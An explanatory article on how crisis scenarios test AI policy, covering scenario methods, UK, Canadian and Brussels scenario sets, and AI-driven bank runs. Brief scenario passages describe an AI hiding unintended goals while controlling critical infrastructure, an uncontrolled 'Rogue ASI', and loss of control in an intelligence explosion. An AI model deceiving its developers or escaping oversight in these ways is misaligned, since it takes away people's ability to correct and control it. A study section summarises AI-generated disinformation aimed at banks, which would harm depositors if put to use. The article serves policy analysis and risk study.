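# Crisis scenarios for AI risks and how they are used to test policy

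## What a crisis scenario is and how it tests a policy

A crisis scenario is a coherent account of how a crisis could unfold, from a first event to its consequences. Writers use it to explore what would follow from that event, not to predict what is most likely. In AI policy, the crises include a run on a bank, courts that stop working and a country that loses the foreign AI systems it relies on. Governments, think tanks, banks and AI companies write these scenarios, and sometimes have officials act them out, to find out where current plans and laws would fail. Most of the AI cases date from 2025 and 2026, but the techniques are decades older and come from nuclear strategy and the oil business.

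Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. What counts as frontier changes quickly. In its 2025 scenario set *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations assumed that the largest training run would at first need 2.5 to 3.5 times more computing each year. Few organisations can build such models, so many countries face AI dependence, which means relying on models, cloud services or chips that another country's companies or government can withdraw.

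An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as logging in, paying, or writing and running code. For example, an agent with access to a customer's bank account can move their savings to another bank, rather than only explaining how to do it, as a chatbot would. The Centre for Future Generations counted agents as economically useful once they could reliably plan and complete well-defined tasks of more than five steps from ordinary low- to average-paid jobs.

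### One bank, four methods

An imaginary mid-sized bank holds 20 billion in deposits, keeps 4 billion in cash and could raise another 1 billion within three days by selling bonds. In a bank run, many depositors withdraw their money because they fear that others will withdraw first, and no bank keeps enough cash to pay everyone at once. Four kinds of work on this danger are easy to confuse.

A **forecast** states how likely an event is, or when to expect it, in a way that someone can later score. An example is "There is a 3% chance that this bank loses a quarter of its deposits in a single week before the end of 2027." In January 2028, anyone can check whether this happened. One outcome is little evidence of a forecaster's skill, but over several hundred such forecasts, events that a good forecaster gives a 3% chance should happen about 3% of the time.

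A **scenario** for the same bank might begin with its payment system failing for two hours on a Tuesday. Worried customers ask AI assistants whether their money is safe, and thousands get the same cautious answer. By evening, customers have withdrawn 2 billion. On Wednesday the bank sells bonds at a loss, and when customers of a second bank hear about it, they start withdrawing too. The scenario now involves systemic risk, the risk that one failure spreads until a whole system, such as banking, stops working. A scenario can be useful even if its writer thinks it improbable, as long as it raises a question that nobody had answered, such as who has the authority to suspend transfers at nine in the evening.

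A **stress test** checks whether an institution or policy would withstand a specified severe shock. Suppose a bank's depositors withdraw 30% of their deposits in three days. The bank must pay out 6 billion but has only 5 billion, so it falls 1 billion short and fails. If the central bank will lend it 2 billion overnight, it survives. The calculation doesn't depend on why the depositors withdrew their money.

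In a **tabletop exercise**, participants play decision-makers and respond to a simulated crisis as new information arrives. For example, the finance ministry, the deposit insurer and the bank's managers meet, and a facilitator tells them that a second bank has asked for help. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, also describes a simpler kind, in which the emergency stays fixed and the group works through a list of problems. In the more advanced kind, scripted messages and the players' own decisions change the situation. Participants don't move real money or staff in a tabletop exercise; FEMA has separate categories for that, called drills and full-scale exercises.

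Planners often combine these methods, since a scenario can supply the shock for a stress test or the script for a tabletop exercise. Forecasting has a different purpose. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023), a review of methods that AI developers could borrow from finance, aviation and nuclear power, lists scenario analysis as a technique for identifying risks and the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and combining expert forecasts, as a technique for analysing risks already identified. So a reader who objects that the Tuesday bank run is unlikely may well be right, but still hasn't said who could suspend the transfers. The story also isn't evidence that a run is coming.

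### Kahn, Wack and the trouble with forecasts

In the late 1940s, Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research institute, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to the management magazine strategy+business. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the French government, RAND and the US military took up scenario planning in the 1950s, and that Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s.

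Pierre Wack, the planner most closely associated with Shell's scenarios, knew Kahn's work. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) objected that forecasts are usually right because they assume tomorrow will look much like today, but that this assumption fails at turning points, when a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent American forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

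Wack's first scenarios did not help much either. In 1970 the planners at Shell's French company combined two open questions, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, to get four futures. Wack wrote that the result was a set of "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". A worldwide set of scenarios the next year also left top managers unable to act. Separating the uncertain from the predetermined did help. Predetermined events are those that have already happened but whose effects have yet to arrive. For example, if heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach the towns downstream on roughly known days. Wack's team studied the interests of each oil-producing country and concluded that Iran, whose reserves were due to decline, would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. In the imaginary bank, the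 speed of phone transfers and the slowness of bond sales are predetermined, while it is uncertain whether anything will set off a run.

According to the standard account, Shell's managers were therefore ready for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, treats that account as partly a myth that Wack and his followers built. According to this history, Shell also used the scenarios to persuade managers, Western governments and the public that big oil companies had a lasting role, and showed the early ones to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting states. Wack's testimony is weak evidence that scenarios improve decisions, a question later researchers studied more directly. The history also gives a reason to ask who wrote a scenario and what they stood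 to gain, for AI companies as much as for Shell.

### Crossing two uncertainties

The French experiment used a two-by-two matrix, as many planners still do. The Government Office for Science's *Futures Toolkit* gives British civil servants instructions for making one.

Participants first list the drivers, which are forces that could change the policy area. They place each driver on a chart by its importance and how certain its direction is. The very important drivers with uncertain directions are called critical uncertainties, and the guide recommends having at least ten to choose from. The group turns each critical uncertainty into an axis between two opposite outcomes, sorts the axes into two independent clusters, and settles on one axis from each. These two axes form four quadrants, each representing a possible future world. Participants describe work, politics and daily life in each world,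 then name the worlds, compare them and write them up. The Government Office for Science warns participants against giving their preferred future a flattering name. It recommends at least eight to twelve people and four to five hours, not counting the writing.

An invented example for AI and banking could take AI dependence as one axis and the powers of banks' AI agents as the other:

| | Agents only advise staff | Agents move money themselves |
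|---|---|---|
| **AI mostly from home** | A faulty model gives bad advice, and staff have time to notice | Many agents react to one signal and empty a bank overnight; the regulator can order the developer to stop them |
| **AI mostly from abroad** | A supplier withdraws its model, and staff carry on slowly by hand | A supplier withdraws its model, payments stop, and few staff remember the manual procedure |

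The bottom right-hand cell shows why the method is useful, because a planner who considered either uncertainty alone would not have thought of that scenario. The axes must be independent. If only foreign models were good enough to act as agents, the top right-hand cell would describe an impossible world and the group would have only three scenarios.

Building scenarios from only two factors leaves out all the others. A planner who also cares about the state of the courts, one AI developer's lead over the rest and the chance of an international treaty has to pick two factors or combine several into one.

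### Combining many uncertainties

Morphological analysis keeps them all. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astronomer, devised the general version of the method. *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* (Johansen, 2018) applies it to a problem from Norwegian defence planning, identifying the external threats the country could face.

The analysts first broke the problem into four parameters and listed the possible values of each. There were four types of actor (a state, a network, a business, individuals), four goals, eight methods and six kinds of means. Taking one value from each list gives 4 × 4 × 8 × 6 = 768 combinations, too many to study one at a time. So the analysts checked the 176 possible pairs of values, since one impossible pair rules out every combination that contains it. Some pairs are logically contradictory, and others conflict with what the analysts believe about the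 world. Ritchey (2015) points out in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* that checking the pairs also tests the concepts, because people cannot judge whether two values fit together until they have agreed what each one means.

Twelve of the 768 combinations remained. The analysts merged similar ones into six classes of scenario: strategic attack, limited attack, coercive diplomacy, terrorist attack, criminality and peacetime military operations.

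The procedure relies on judgement, and a single decision can remove many scenarios. The Norwegian group decided that no state could take military control of the whole country, because Russia was the only candidate and, in their assessment, lacked the capacity. Ruling out that pair removed every scenario whose goal was regime change, a quarter of the original box. Johansen acknowledges that a different decision on any pair would change the outcome.

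The Centre for Future Generations used the same method for AI. Its staff began with 25 parameters, kept nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold or whether a binding international safety agreement exists. The nine questions allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, and each pair of answers the staff ruled out removed 128 of them. For example, they ruled out an all-out AI race between the US and China without the research speed-up, because they thought governments would make AI a security priority only if that speed-up happened. They grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines, revised these with 20 outside experts and chose not to estimate how likely each one was.

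The team also left out worlds with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It said openly that it did this because misuse was more relevant to policymakers, not because such worlds are unlikely. That is a sensible choice for finding weak points, but it means that the set can't be used to estimate probabilities. If most scenarios in a collection end badly, that may be because the calm ones were not useful to the people who put it together.

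Morphological analysis produces a list of situations but not the chain of events that leads to each one, which somebody still has to write. For rare disasters, Johansen describes a proposal by the researchers Wright and Goodwin to reason backwards, by assuming that the disaster has happened and then working out which conditions must have been in place. This method suits crisis scenarios well because planners who reason forward from present trends seldom arrive at a war or a bank run.

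### Putting a policy through the set

Once the scenarios are written, the test can take under two hours. In the version the Government Office for Science recommends, each group takes one scenario, imagines that the world is as described and judges every policy option as robust, redundant or in need of modification. The organiser collects the verdicts in a table with policies down the side and scenarios across the top. Options that work in every scenario go forward, and those that work in only some can become contingency plans. The most important rule is that participants may not change the scenario to rescue a policy they like.

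When every policy fails in at least one scenario, a table with three colours isn't enough to choose between them, so planners can put numbers in the cells instead. Suppose a government can afford one of three policies. Policy A is a large emergency fund for banks. Policy B spreads the same money over backup systems, trained staff and manual procedures in many institutions. Policy C is a national reserve of computing power and AI models. The losses below, in billions, are invented. The figure in brackets is the regret, which is how much more a policy loses in a scenario than the best policy for that scenario.

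| | Bank run | Court failure | AI cut-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy A** | 2 (0) | 9 (4) | 9 (7) | 7 |
| **Policy B** | 6 (4) | 5 (0) | 6 (4) | 4 |
| **Policy C** | 9 (7) | 9 (4) | 2 (0) | 7 |

In the bank run, A is the best policy, with a loss of 2. B's loss is 6, so its regret is 4, the amount by which its loss exceeds that of the best policy. C's loss is 9, so its regret is 7. In the court failure, B is best with a loss of 5, and A and C each have a regret of 4. In the AI cut-off, C is best with a loss of 2, and A has a regret of 7 and B a regret of 4. A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret small will choose B. B is the robust policy because it does tolerably well in all the scenarios, although it is the best choice in only one.

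The table contains no probabilities, and adding them can change which policy is best. If the three crises are equally likely, B has the lowest average loss, about 5.7 against 6.7 for the others. If the bank run instead has a probability of one half and the other two crises a quarter each, the average loss is 5.5 for A and 5.75 for B, so a government that trusts those odds should prefer A, the bank fund. The regret rule is meant for people who do not trust any odds they could assign.

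The choice of rule also matters. If a government can survive any loss up to 6, only B keeps it safe in all three crises. If it can survive losses only up to 4, it survives none of the crises under B, but one under A and one under C.

Adding a crisis that nobody listed can change which policy looks best. Suppose the table had a fourth column for a long failure of the electricity grid, with losses, again invented, of 1 for A, 9 for B and 3 for C. B's regret there would be 8, the largest in the table, and the robust policy would become the one to avoid. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes a way to widen the search, in which analysts use computers to run each strategy through a vast number of plausible futures. But they can vary only the factors that somebody thought to include. The Norwegian box had 768 combinations, but it sorted threats by who was acting and what they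 wanted, so it had no place for an accident.

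## Scenario sets written for policymakers

A department that wants to test a policy against the future of AI can write its own scenarios or use an existing set. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published by the UK Government Office for Science in June 2026, is meant to give every department a common baseline. Canada's government helped to run a similar exercise in 2025, and the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels published its own set the same year. These sets describe the state of the world around 2030, whereas the earlier example described a bad week at one bank. Any department can use scenarios this broad, but their breadth makes it harder to show that a particular policy would fail.

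### Five British futures

The Government Office for Science built its futures from six critical uncertainties. Capability is how fast AI improves and which human skills it matches. Distribution and model access covers how many companies and countries build frontier AI and who can afford to use it. Security covers whether AI stays under human control and how well criminals and hostile states exploit it. Adoption is how widely people use AI and how much they let it do alone. Labour displacement is how far AI replaces workers, and global cooperation is how far countries work together on AI. Each future has a score from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

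| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI well beyond that of early 2026. The scores are also rough, since Slow Burn has a 3 for access in its narrative but a 2 in the annex that lists changes.

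In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, AI companies lose much of their market value and most employers give AI agents little freedom. Progress slows in Open Frontier too, but freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best closed ones, so AI becomes cheap for both honest businesses and attackers. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, equally capable AI replaces many of those people. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost everything from 2029, and the leading system controls critical infrastructure while hiding goals its developers never intended. None of the scenarios is given a probability.

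They also left out any response by the British government, so that officials could test a range of responses. If Transformation Economy already contained a national retraining scheme, an official testing one would have no world without it for comparison. Leaving out responses also means that the worst passages describe a Britain that does nothing, which is another reason not to read them as forecasts. But the rule is hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, including Britain, have agreed on safety standards for the most capable AI, so an official who wants to know whether Britain should join such an agreement starts from a world in which it already has.

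The first version of the set was written in 2023 but not made public until April 2025. More than 70 experts contributed to it. Five uncertainties, each with two extremes, gave 32 combinations. The team cut these to 13 that made sense, and the experts voted for the final five. For the 2026 version, the Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption, because heavy use of AI need not mean heavy job losses. It raised the adoption score of the future with mass unemployment from 3 to 5, since so many people could lose their jobs only if most firms used AI. It merged two futures about dangerous AI into Take-Off and added Augmented Growth in the freed place to balance risks with opportunities. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the office no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively.

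### Who pays in the Transformation Economy

In this scenario, AI can do most remote computer work from 2029 onward. Two American companies own the systems that most people rely on, and the best freely downloadable models are about 18 months behind. An AI worker costs far less than a human one, so firms that are slow to automate lose business to faster ones. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, often at lower pay, and companies in many sectors almost stop hiring beginners. People have less money to spend, which cancels nearly all the growth that AI should have brought. Much of the profit from AI leaves the country.

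The government then collects less tax on wages while more people claim benefits. The narrative has no figures for this, but an invented example shows how the two effects add up. Suppose a million workers who each pay £8,000 a year in tax on their wages, or £8 billion in total, lose their jobs. Half find worse-paid work and pay £6,000 each, so the tax falls by £5 billion to £3 billion. The other half each receive £10,000 a year in support, which costs another £5 billion. The government is £10 billion a year worse off, not counting any spending on retraining.

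If a minister planned to pay for retraining out of income tax, the money would therefore disappear when people needed it. The same plan could work in Augmented Growth, where unemployment stays level and real wages grow as fast as they did in the 2000s. AI is equally capable in both futures, so a minister who considered only how capable AI will become would miss the problem. The policy question is what Britain could tax once income has moved from British wages to foreign companies' profits. Taxing those companies would also be difficult, because Britain could not do without their AI, and in this future a country's access to the best systems can depend on its relations with Washington.

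### How officials are meant to use the set

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the 2030 they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they test a policy against all five futures, as in the office's *Futures Toolkit*, and also ask who would lose. This is looser than a bank's stress test because nobody specifies the size of the shock. The third exercise adds a surprise, such as the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. For example, the government and the AI companies might agree on safety checks, then find that nobody can test a general-purpose system for every use.

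The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the set. It treated highly capable AI as a certainty and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then extended these scenarios further into the future and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about them. These changes made the exercise more relevant to the department but weaker as a test. A plan to train fewer radiologists because AI will soon read the scans might succeed in all three futures but fail in Slow Burn, where public opposition keeps AI out of some kinds of health care. In its account of the exercise, the department explains its method but names no policy that changed as a result. The Government Office for Science says departments have used the 2023 set widely, but it too cites no decision that the scenarios changed.

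### A day in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry met in Ottawa to discuss more extreme futures. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes the futures and summarises the discussion without naming the speakers.

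The organisers combined five possible rates of progress, two answers to whether people can control AI, and three numbers of leading developers (many, a few or one). That gave 30 combinations, from which they chose five. They favoured combinations with fast progress because they thought governments neglected that possibility. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) vastly exceeds them.

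- **AI Stall:** AI barely improves, but businesses, governments and criminals all adopt it.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI beats people at many tasks and may be one discovery away from AGI.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more companies or states each control an ASI.
- **Hyperpower:** a single company or state controls the only one.
- **Rogue ASI:** nobody controls it, and humanity may not survive.

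Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unlikely that people could control an ASI built within a few years. They still included two futures in which people do control one, because some companies and politicians are aiming for that.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should act now on the hardest futures even if they are unlikely. If AGI or ASI had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, the consequences would still be so large that a government without a plan would be irresponsible. Waiting for proof also wouldn't help against a rogue ASI, because people probably couldn't stop it once it existed. They want governments to start as soon as possible on both the "no regrets" actions, which help in most futures, and the "necessary bets", which matter in only one. Planners would normally carry out the first and keep the second ready for later, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota call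 the cost of starting both relatively modest.

The 5% argument is a good reason to have a plan, but it doesn't help much in deciding what the plan should contain. Suppose a measure costs 1 billion and would halve a loss of 1,000 billion that has a 5% chance of happening. On average it saves 25 billion, so it is worth buying. But if the loss is large enough, the same calculation justifies almost any measure that might help a little. To choose between measures, a government has to know how much each would reduce the danger, and the Canadian report has no such estimates. Some of the report's bets also conflict, so a government can prepare for them all but can't carry them all out at once. The bet for AI Stall is to remove rules that slow adoption, while the bet for Precarious Precipice is for countries to agree, if necessary, to limit how much of society they automate.

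The discussion of Hyperpower exposed a more specific gap, the lack of a plan beyond relying on an ally's goodwill. The group that imagined China in control found no benefits, and one member called it the worst thing that could happen. Several people thought American control would be less dangerous because the United States is Canada's ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed, some suggested that Canada should "hope to be on their good side". The exercise could expose this gap because the organisers had said which country held the ASI. The group that imagined American control worried that a rival might launch a nuclear strike before the American lead grew too large.

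### Ten endings from Brussels

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, presents five core scenarios as dated stories. They differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer dominates, and each has two endings. Plateau, in which AI hits technical limits, leads to a "bright winter" of modest, useful products or to "decentralised mayhem". Big AI, in which a few American companies dominate, ends in a lively "agent economy" or in "silicon blackmail". In Diplomacy, governments cooperate after safety scares, which leads to either a working licensing system or a pause that collapses. The set also includes scenarios with faster progress, up to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that people may lose control of it.

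The two endings of a scenario share the same past, so a reader can see what causes them to differ. In both endings of Big AI, the US government restricts the release of powerful, freely downloadable models in 2027, and Europe resists. In the ending called "the agent economy", a European company has by then trained a competitive model on a new European computing cluster. One large American company leaves the EU, four stay, and Europe copes. In "silicon blackmail", Europe has no such substitute. The EU steps up enforcement of its technology laws, and two American companies suspend their services. The remaining three later demand weaker rules and hint that they will leave too. The European Commission refuses, the companies begin to pause their operations, and Europe struggles to keep essential digital services running.

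Strict enforcement succeeds in one ending and fails in the other, depending on whether European customers have another supplier. This result is useful to the Commission. It also matters to the Netherlands, where Clingendael's *From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (2025) makes EU digital dependency the theme of one of its three futures. But CFG assumed that the European model would be good. The story shows what Europe would need to withstand such pressure, but it isn't evidence that building a computing cluster would provide it.

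### What 2026 has already overtaken

Scenarios with specific dates go out of date quickly. In the Plateau scenario, money for huge data centres is getting harder to find by early 2026, and by the end of that year a shortage of data and funding stops companies from training ever-larger models. But outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% in 2025, according to figures that the Government Office for Science cites. A plateau could still come, but the funding shortage did not begin on the scenario's schedule.

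The Canadian futures have also changed. The table of combinations from the Ottawa workshop defines a stall as AI in 2030 being similar to AI in 2025, while the narrative published in 2026 uses 2026 as the baseline. A stall that began in 2025 is no longer possible. In Precarious Precipice, AI agents in 2030 complete programming tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. By February 2026, the best models already had about an even chance of completing software tasks that take people 12 hours, according to figures from the research group METR cited by the Government Office for Science.

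Two of the five British futures, the slow ones called Slow Burn and Open Frontier, assume that AI in 2030 helps scientists but can't make breakthroughs by itself. The Government Office for Science considers forming hypotheses and designing experiments much harder for AI than programming, where a computer can check the answer. But it also sees early signs of progress on original insights, and it cites a case in which AI enabled a moderate breakthrough in AI research. If that progress continues, both futures will be out of date before 2030.

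The most plausible slow future may therefore be one where AI is very capable but organisations are slow to use it. None of the five British narratives covers this. All three with a capability score of 3 or more have an adoption score of 4 or 5, because the authors generally assumed that better AI spreads faster. They acknowledge that law, habit or restricted access could prevent this. A department that tests a policy only against these five narratives could overlook the possibility that its competitors and attackers have excellent AI while its own staff are not allowed to use it.

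In its scenarios with high adoption and job losses, the Government Office for Science assumed that Britain would keep its access to foreign models, an assumption that has already failed once. On 12 June 2026, three days before the scenarios were published, the American AI company Anthropic switched off two of its newest models after a US export-control decision, and users in Europe lost them without warning. CFG had imagined the first American companies withdrawing from Europe in 2027, in a dispute over regulation. The actual interruption came about a year earlier and began with a decision by the American government.

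### Whether a broad future can fail a policy

Knowing the direction of a change, even without its exact size, is sometimes enough to reveal a policy's weakness. Retraining funded by income tax fails if wages fall, and strict enforcement against foreign suppliers is risky if there is no other supplier. Broad scenarios are useful for finding such weaknesses, especially when two scenarios differ in only a few respects.

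Many emergency plans fail because a sum is too small, a decision comes six hours late or two agencies each expect the other to act. Transformation Economy has one sentence on payment systems, which says that building AI into them increases the possible damage from cyberattacks. A bank regulator can't use this to test its own plan, because the sentence gives no amount, time limit or institution. The Government Office for Science deliberately kept its narratives general and asks departments to write more specific ones for their own areas. A bank regulator would need to choose a bank, decide how much money leaves it and how quickly, and work out who would have to do what by when.

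## A bank run started by false rumours

A hypothetical bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 25 in cash and loans that will bring in 85 if it keeps them until the borrowers repay. Its assets are worth 110, so it is solvent, with 10 to spare. But a buyer with no time to check the borrowers will pay only 70% of what the loans are worth, or 59.5. If every depositor asked for their money at once, the bank could raise only 84.5.

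It can cope with smaller withdrawals. The first 25 comes out of cash. After that, the bank gives up a loan worth 1 for every 0.70 it pays out. If depositors withdraw a total of W, and W is more than 25, the bank has to sell loans with a full value of (W − 25)/0.7. It can still repay everyone who stayed as long as the loans it has left cover the deposits it has left:

85 − (W − 25)/0.7 ≥ 100 − W

This holds until W reaches about 48.

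| Withdrawn | Full value of loans sold | Loans left | Still owed | What those who waited can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 85 | 75 | Everything |
| 40 | 21.4 | 63.6 | 60 | Everything |
| 48.3 | 33.3 | 51.7 | 51.7 | Everything, with nothing to spare |
| 60 | 50 | 35 | 40 | 88% |
| 84.5 | 85 | 0 | 15.5 | Nothing |

A depositor can safely wait if they expect others to withdraw 40, but should withdraw quickly if they expect 60, because those who wait will then lose an eighth of their money. If enough depositors expect 60, their own withdrawals make the expectation come true, even though the borrowers are as reliable as before. Even a depositor who knows that the rumour is false should withdraw if they think that enough other people believe it.

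The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained the logic of bank runs in 1983. In their model, calm and panic are both equilibria, meaning that no single depositor gains by acting differently if the others don't change what they are doing. Banks are vulnerable to runs because of the service they provide, which is funding long-term loans with deposits that people can withdraw at any time.

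The run on Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 showed how fast a modern run can be. Depositors withdrew $42 billion in 24 hours, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. That was about a quarter of the bank's deposits, nearly as large a share in one day as the first section's stress test assumed in three. But the run followed real news, because the bank had just announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bond sales, and more than nine-tenths of its deposits were above the limit of American deposit insurance. The case is therefore little evidence of what a false story can do to a sound bank.

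### £10 of adverts

In February 2025, the British research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper published a study of whether false rumours made with AI could start a bank run. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated 'fake news' could harm banks* (2025), they used generative AI to make false headlines, fake websites and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was unsafe. They imagined a campaign that would spread this material through imitation news sites, automated accounts and targeted adverts. In one test they generated 1,000 posts in under a minute.

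The researchers polled 500 UK residents about such content. After seeing it, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% said they were somewhat likely to, Tech Monitor reported. The researchers estimated that £10 spent on adverts could move up to £1 million in deposits. The published figures allow a reader to rebuild most of that estimate:

1. A thousand adverts reach a thousand people, who respond as the people in the poll did.
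2. At least 405 of them move their money. This matches a simple discount that counts 80% of the "extremely likely" and half of the "somewhat likely": 269 + 136 = 405.
3. Each moves £8,267, the average UK account balance, which makes about £3.3 million.
4. Some people pass the story on, which raises the total to £10.7 million. About 80% of those polled said they were likely to share it.
5. Without sharing, £1 million is the money of 121 people, and persuading 121 takes about 300 viewers. So £10 has to buy 300 views, at about 3 pence each. With sharing, 93 views are enough, at about 11 pence each.

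The price of advertising hardly matters, because even if it were ten times higher, £100 of advertising would still move £1 million, which is alarmingly cheap. The small sample isn't the main problem either, since the margin of error on the 33.6% is about four percentage points either way.

The estimate depends much more on the first two steps. People scroll past most adverts on social media, but they look at what a researcher shows them in a poll. Saying you would move your money is also much easier than opening another account and moving it. If one viewer in 50 takes in the advert, and one in ten of the people the study counted as leaving really leaves, the £1 million falls to £2,000. These two fractions are invented, but neither is extreme.

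The imaginary bank in the first section had 20 billion in deposits and could raise 5 billion in three days. If those amounts are in pounds, an attacker could drain £5 billion for £50,000 at the study's rate, or for £25 million at the lower rate. Either way, about 600,000 customers of that one bank would have to leave, whereas the people in a national poll keep their money in many different banks.

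The calculation also leaves out what makes runs dangerous, because it treats each person as deciding alone, so twice as many adverts move twice as much money. In the bank that owes 100, the effect of a rumour depends on how close withdrawals already are to 48. A campaign that moves another 5 would make the bank fail if withdrawals were already at 45, but not if they were at 10. The study's figure is therefore too high for a quiet week and could be too low when people are already nervous.

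Deposit insurance is another reason for doubt. When the poll took place, the British scheme covered £85,000 per person at each bank, about ten times the average balance in the calculation. Most of the people who said they would move their money were fully insured. The poll doesn't show whether they didn't know about the insurance, didn't trust it, or would have remembered it before making the transfer.

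The researchers also had a commercial interest in the result, because they advised banks to monitor social media, hire disinformation specialists and assess which customers are most vulnerable, all services that firms like theirs can sell. A bank should want someone else to repeat the poll before spending much money on the result, though the researchers' interest doesn't make the poll wrong. Woody Malouf, head of financial crime at the fintech company Revolut, called such a bank run unlikely but possible when Reuters asked about the study.

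### Rumours that did empty banks

Rumours have started bank runs without AI. In December 1973, schoolgirls on a train in Toyokawa, Japan, joked about the dangers of working at a bank. Within days the joke had turned into a rumour that the local credit association was about to fail, and its customers queued to withdraw their money. In June 2014, customers of First Investment Bank in Bulgaria withdrew about 800 million leva (€400 million) in a few hours after claims spread by text message and email that the bank was in trouble. In May 2019, customers of Metro Bank in London went to empty their safe deposit boxes after false messages spread on WhatsApp.

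All three institutions survived. In the two recent cases, the rumour was related to a real problem. Another large Bulgarian bank had closed a week earlier after its own run, and Metro Bank had admitted in January 2019 that it had understated the risk of many of its loans. The British researchers also argued that networks of automated accounts sped up the collapse of the American bank First Republic in 2023. But First Republic's customers had good reasons to leave even without bots, because the bank had many uninsured deposits and many mortgages at low fixed rates, and Silicon Valley Bank had just failed.

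These few cases can't show how often a rumour succeeds, because nobody keeps a record of the rumours that customers ignored. They do suggest that an attacker would do best to wait for bad news about a bank and exaggerate it.

The OECD's monitoring page *AI-Driven Fake News Could Trigger Bank Runs, UK Study Warns* (2025) lists the British study as a hazard, the OECD's category for harm that could plausibly happen but hasn't. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) studied influence campaigns in *Cheap Tricks*, written for Graphika, a company that analyses online networks. They found that AI had made such campaigns faster and larger, but that the material was still of low quality. AI has improved a good deal since then, so low quality is not much of a defence.

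### What changes when machines decide whether to run

In the scenario so far, AI has only written the rumour. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, study what happens when AI also decides whether to withdraw. Their model has many investors, some human and some AI, who each choose to run or stay. The financial system has a resilience θ, the share of investors who can run before it breaks. Running pays 0. Staying always costs c but earns b only if the system survives, so investors who stay gain b − c if it survives and lose c if it breaks.

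No investor knows exactly how resilient the system is or what the others will do. An investor who is exactly undecided between running and staying treats every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. If θ is the share that must run to cause a crisis, this investor's estimate of the chance of avoiding one is also θ. Staying costs c and earns b if there is no crisis, so it is worth θb − c on average, which is zero when θ = c/b. Investors run when θ is below this threshold and stay when it is above. If c is 6 and b is 10, the threshold is 0.6.

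AI enters the model in three ways. The first is by giving investors better information. This does not move the threshold, because c/b does not depend on how well informed investors are, but it does make runs more abrupt. Badly informed investors disagree, so some leave a weak bank early and a few leave a sound one by mistake. Well-informed investors all stay until the threshold is reached and then all leave. A regulator who relied on a few early withdrawals as a warning would no longer get one.

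The second is shared information. AI systems learn from similar data and read the same news, so they give more weight to signals that everyone can see. If public signals are precise enough compared with private ones, calm and panic both become possible again, as in Diamond and Dybvig's model, and which one occurs depends on the public signal. A false rumour can do the most damage under these conditions. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that even a small, coordinated piece of misinformation could push beliefs past the tipping point. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) compares a deepfake of a failing bank to a hoax of 1814, when a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover with false news of Napoleon's death and London share prices rose. When AI both produces the fake and reacts to it, the run can start before anyone has checked the story.

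Speed is the third. Suppose AI investors always get their money out in time, while humans succeed only with probability p. If μ is the share of investors that are AI, the threshold becomes:

θ* = (c/b) × [(1 − μ)p + μ]

The bank that owes 100 fails when depositors withdraw about 48% of its deposits, so its resilience is roughly 0.48. If c/b stays at 0.6 and humans succeed half the time, the threshold is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 with no AI and 0.45 when half the depositors use AI. The bank is safe in both cases. Once more than 60% use AI, the threshold rises above 0.48 and depositors run on the bank, even though its loans and cash have not changed.

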